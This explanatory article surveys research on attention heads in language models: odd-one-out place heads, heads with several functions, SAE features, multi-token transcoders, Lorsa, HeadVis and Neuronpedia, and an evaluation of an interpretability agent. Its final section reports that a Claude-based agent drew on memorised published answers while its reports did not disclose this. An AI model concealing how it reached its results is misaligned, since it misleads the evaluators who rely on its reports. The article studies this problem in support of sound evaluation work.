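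The dataset contained 185 generated sentences, each of which named five cities and said they were all in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored which country each city was in would do this about 20% of the time, if the order of the cities made no difference.

The head's weights show how this happens. After subtracting the averages, the researchers measured cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the residual stream, countries were somewhat similar to their own cities, at 0.17. Applying the head's query and key weights gave a similarity of −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for other cities, so the head gives a low score to the country's own cities.

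The head's behaviour was much less clear on natural text. Some examples mentioned no places, and others mentioned several from the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed a Zambia feature at that "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the feature there, which the later head's attention map alone could not have shown.

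Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. For 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This fits the idea that the head suppresses matches, but also shows that Ivory Coast was an unusually strong case. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

### Several functions in one head, one function in several

A head can have unrelated functions because it can write in many independent directions. It could use one direction for years and another for parts of words, and later layers could distinguish them from its output alone. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Storing features in overlapping combinations of units like this is called superposition.

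To estimate how many heads have several functions, Kissane and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to each SAE feature. Their SAEs describe the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, so each feature direction has 768 entries, 64 for each head, and the length of a head's part indicates how much it contributes. If two heads' parts have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the heads' shares are 57% and 43%. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers read the ten features in which its share was largest. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

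That figure may be too high, because an SAE can split one broad function into features that look unrelated. The answer-selection head has separate features for quiz answers and sentiment, so it might well fail this test.

One function can also involve several heads, so looking at one head alone can give the wrong idea of what they do together. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between "Mary" and "store", and another divides it equally between "Mary" and "gave". Neither singles out "Mary", but if both write the same information along the same direction, their total weight is 1.0 for "Mary" and 0.5 for each of the other words.

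### Units other than heads

If individual functions don't correspond to individual heads, one can try to describe attention with other units, such as the SAE features of Kissane and colleagues. These features describe only the heads' outputs and leave the model's attention unchanged, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did.

Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to solve a puzzle about GPT-2's indirect object circuit. Early heads in the circuit pass on the position of the repeated name, but it was unknown how they encode it. Three SAE features in layer 5 suggested that the signal is whether the name came before or after the word "and". To check this without SAEs, they patched in activations from sentences with different names and extra words but the same order around "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to zeroing the same outputs. Changing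 only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

Multi-token transcoders also describe how information moves. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, present them as preliminary work from Anthropic. An encoder computes feature activations at each source position j. Each feature then has its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, which carries it to position i:

$$g_m(i) = \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{m,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, f_m(j)$$

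The weight c_{m,h}, which can be negative, indicates how much feature m relies on head h. A decoder turns the results into the output of the attention layer, or of the whole layer including the MLP. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that functions are spread over heads.

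Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the attention layer with thousands of new heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained about 32,000 for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, but let only 128 of them write at any position. Each new head learns its own attention pattern, carries a single number and writes along a single direction:

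$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,\big(x_j\, w_v^h\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

For "36+62=", three Lorsa heads together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, which leaves only 36.

| Unit | What it replaces | Source of the attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Joined head outputs | The model's own |
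| Multi-token transcoder feature | Attention layer, with or without the MLP | Fixed mixtures of the model's own |
| Lorsa head | Attention layer | Learned from scratch |

In automated tests on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and harder in 3, with no significant difference in the rest. To limit the number of weights, groups of 128 heads in the Llama version share the same queries and keys, so the heads are not fully independent. The replacement still has eight times as many weights as the original layer, and most of its heads are inactive.

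He and colleagues report that about 25% of the Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. For example, one that predicts a repeated "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They require a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head and makes sense only when several are examined together, whereas heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both recognisable induction heads.

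Their main objection to all three alternatives is that each unit writes along one direction (a rank-one output), so it can vary only the strength of what it writes. A head that copies any repeated token needs many directions, so these methods split it into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "'board' comes next by induction", and Lorsa has separate heads for repeated last names and repeated abbreviations.

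Induction features in multi-token transcoders often rely on nearly the same mixture of heads, so one could try to put the pieces back together by grouping features with similar mixtures. But when Jermyn and colleagues grouped features this way, the group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, with no obvious line between narrow and broad functions. The answer-selection head may also perform a single function that no small number of directions can capture, in which case even the right unit would be difficult to describe.

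### What Anthropic released, and Neuronpedia's version

Anthropic's public code repository for HeadVis, *headvis*, contains a working browser interface, but the program that computes the data and the server that handles live requests are only outlines with detailed specifications. Users are meant to complete them for their own model, preferably with Anthropic's coding assistant. Anthropic doesn't maintain the repository.

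To use QK and OV attribution, users have to supply a trained set of features. For Haiku, Luger and colleagues used an internal dictionary of 10 million features. Their public demonstration covers some of Haiku's heads and includes saved attributions for a few examples. A second demonstration covers all the heads of Gemma 3 1B.

They also write that the release leaves out two functions that were essential to the same-set case: typing in new sentences, and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The repository specifies a server function for new sentences, but the user has to write it. The specification includes no function for ablating or patching a head, so anyone who wants to test an idea has to take the layer and head number to another tool.

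Most researchers will find it easier to start with the hosted version. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced on 9 June that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Users can find heads by four scores. Neuronpedia's page for Gemma 3 12B lists these as induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Every head has its own link, and users can download the data.

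All the pages use text from the Pile, a large collection of documents and code, with copyrighted material removed. Several of the models are chat models, so a head that matters mainly in conversations could look unimportant on these pages. Neuronpedia also hosts Lorsa for one model, Qwen3-1.7B. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), the Lorsa pages list the feature pairs behind each head's attention.

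### An AI agent with head-level tools

People would need a very long time to read examples for 36,000 heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave the job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent could use TransformerLens to view attention patterns, patch activations and apply the logit lens to chosen heads. It wrote its own test prompts, proposed several hypotheses and continued until it settled on one, which took an average of 14 tool calls per component. A second step grouped components with similar functions.

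Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 heads. The agent was told which components belonged to each circuit and had to explain what they did. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in one step.

Closer inspection showed that the scores didn't measure what they were supposed to, because some published labels were doubtful. One study had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent found that on 150 texts from the Pile, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right for the indirect object sentences it came from, but an agent that described the head's wider behaviour would lose points.

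Scoring by matching final answers also gives no credit for good experiments. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, which the one-step version couldn't do, but the scores didn't reflect this.

The most serious problem was that Claude had memorised some of the answers. When asked about the indirect object circuit without running any experiments, it listed the groups of heads and many of the correct head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone. Its normal reports hadn't revealed this, because they didn't mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms.

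Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones to find out how much the model relied on memory. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the scores, but the model may have used it to fill gaps in noisy data. A newer model might design better experiments, but it has probably also seen more of the published answers.

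Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of heads without a published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the QK circuits and, separately, the OV circuits of each pair of heads, and used the average change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores for groupings that put heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

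This way of scoring avoids the problem of doubtful labels by ignoring the agent's explanations. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them previous-token heads would score as well as one that also described them correctly.
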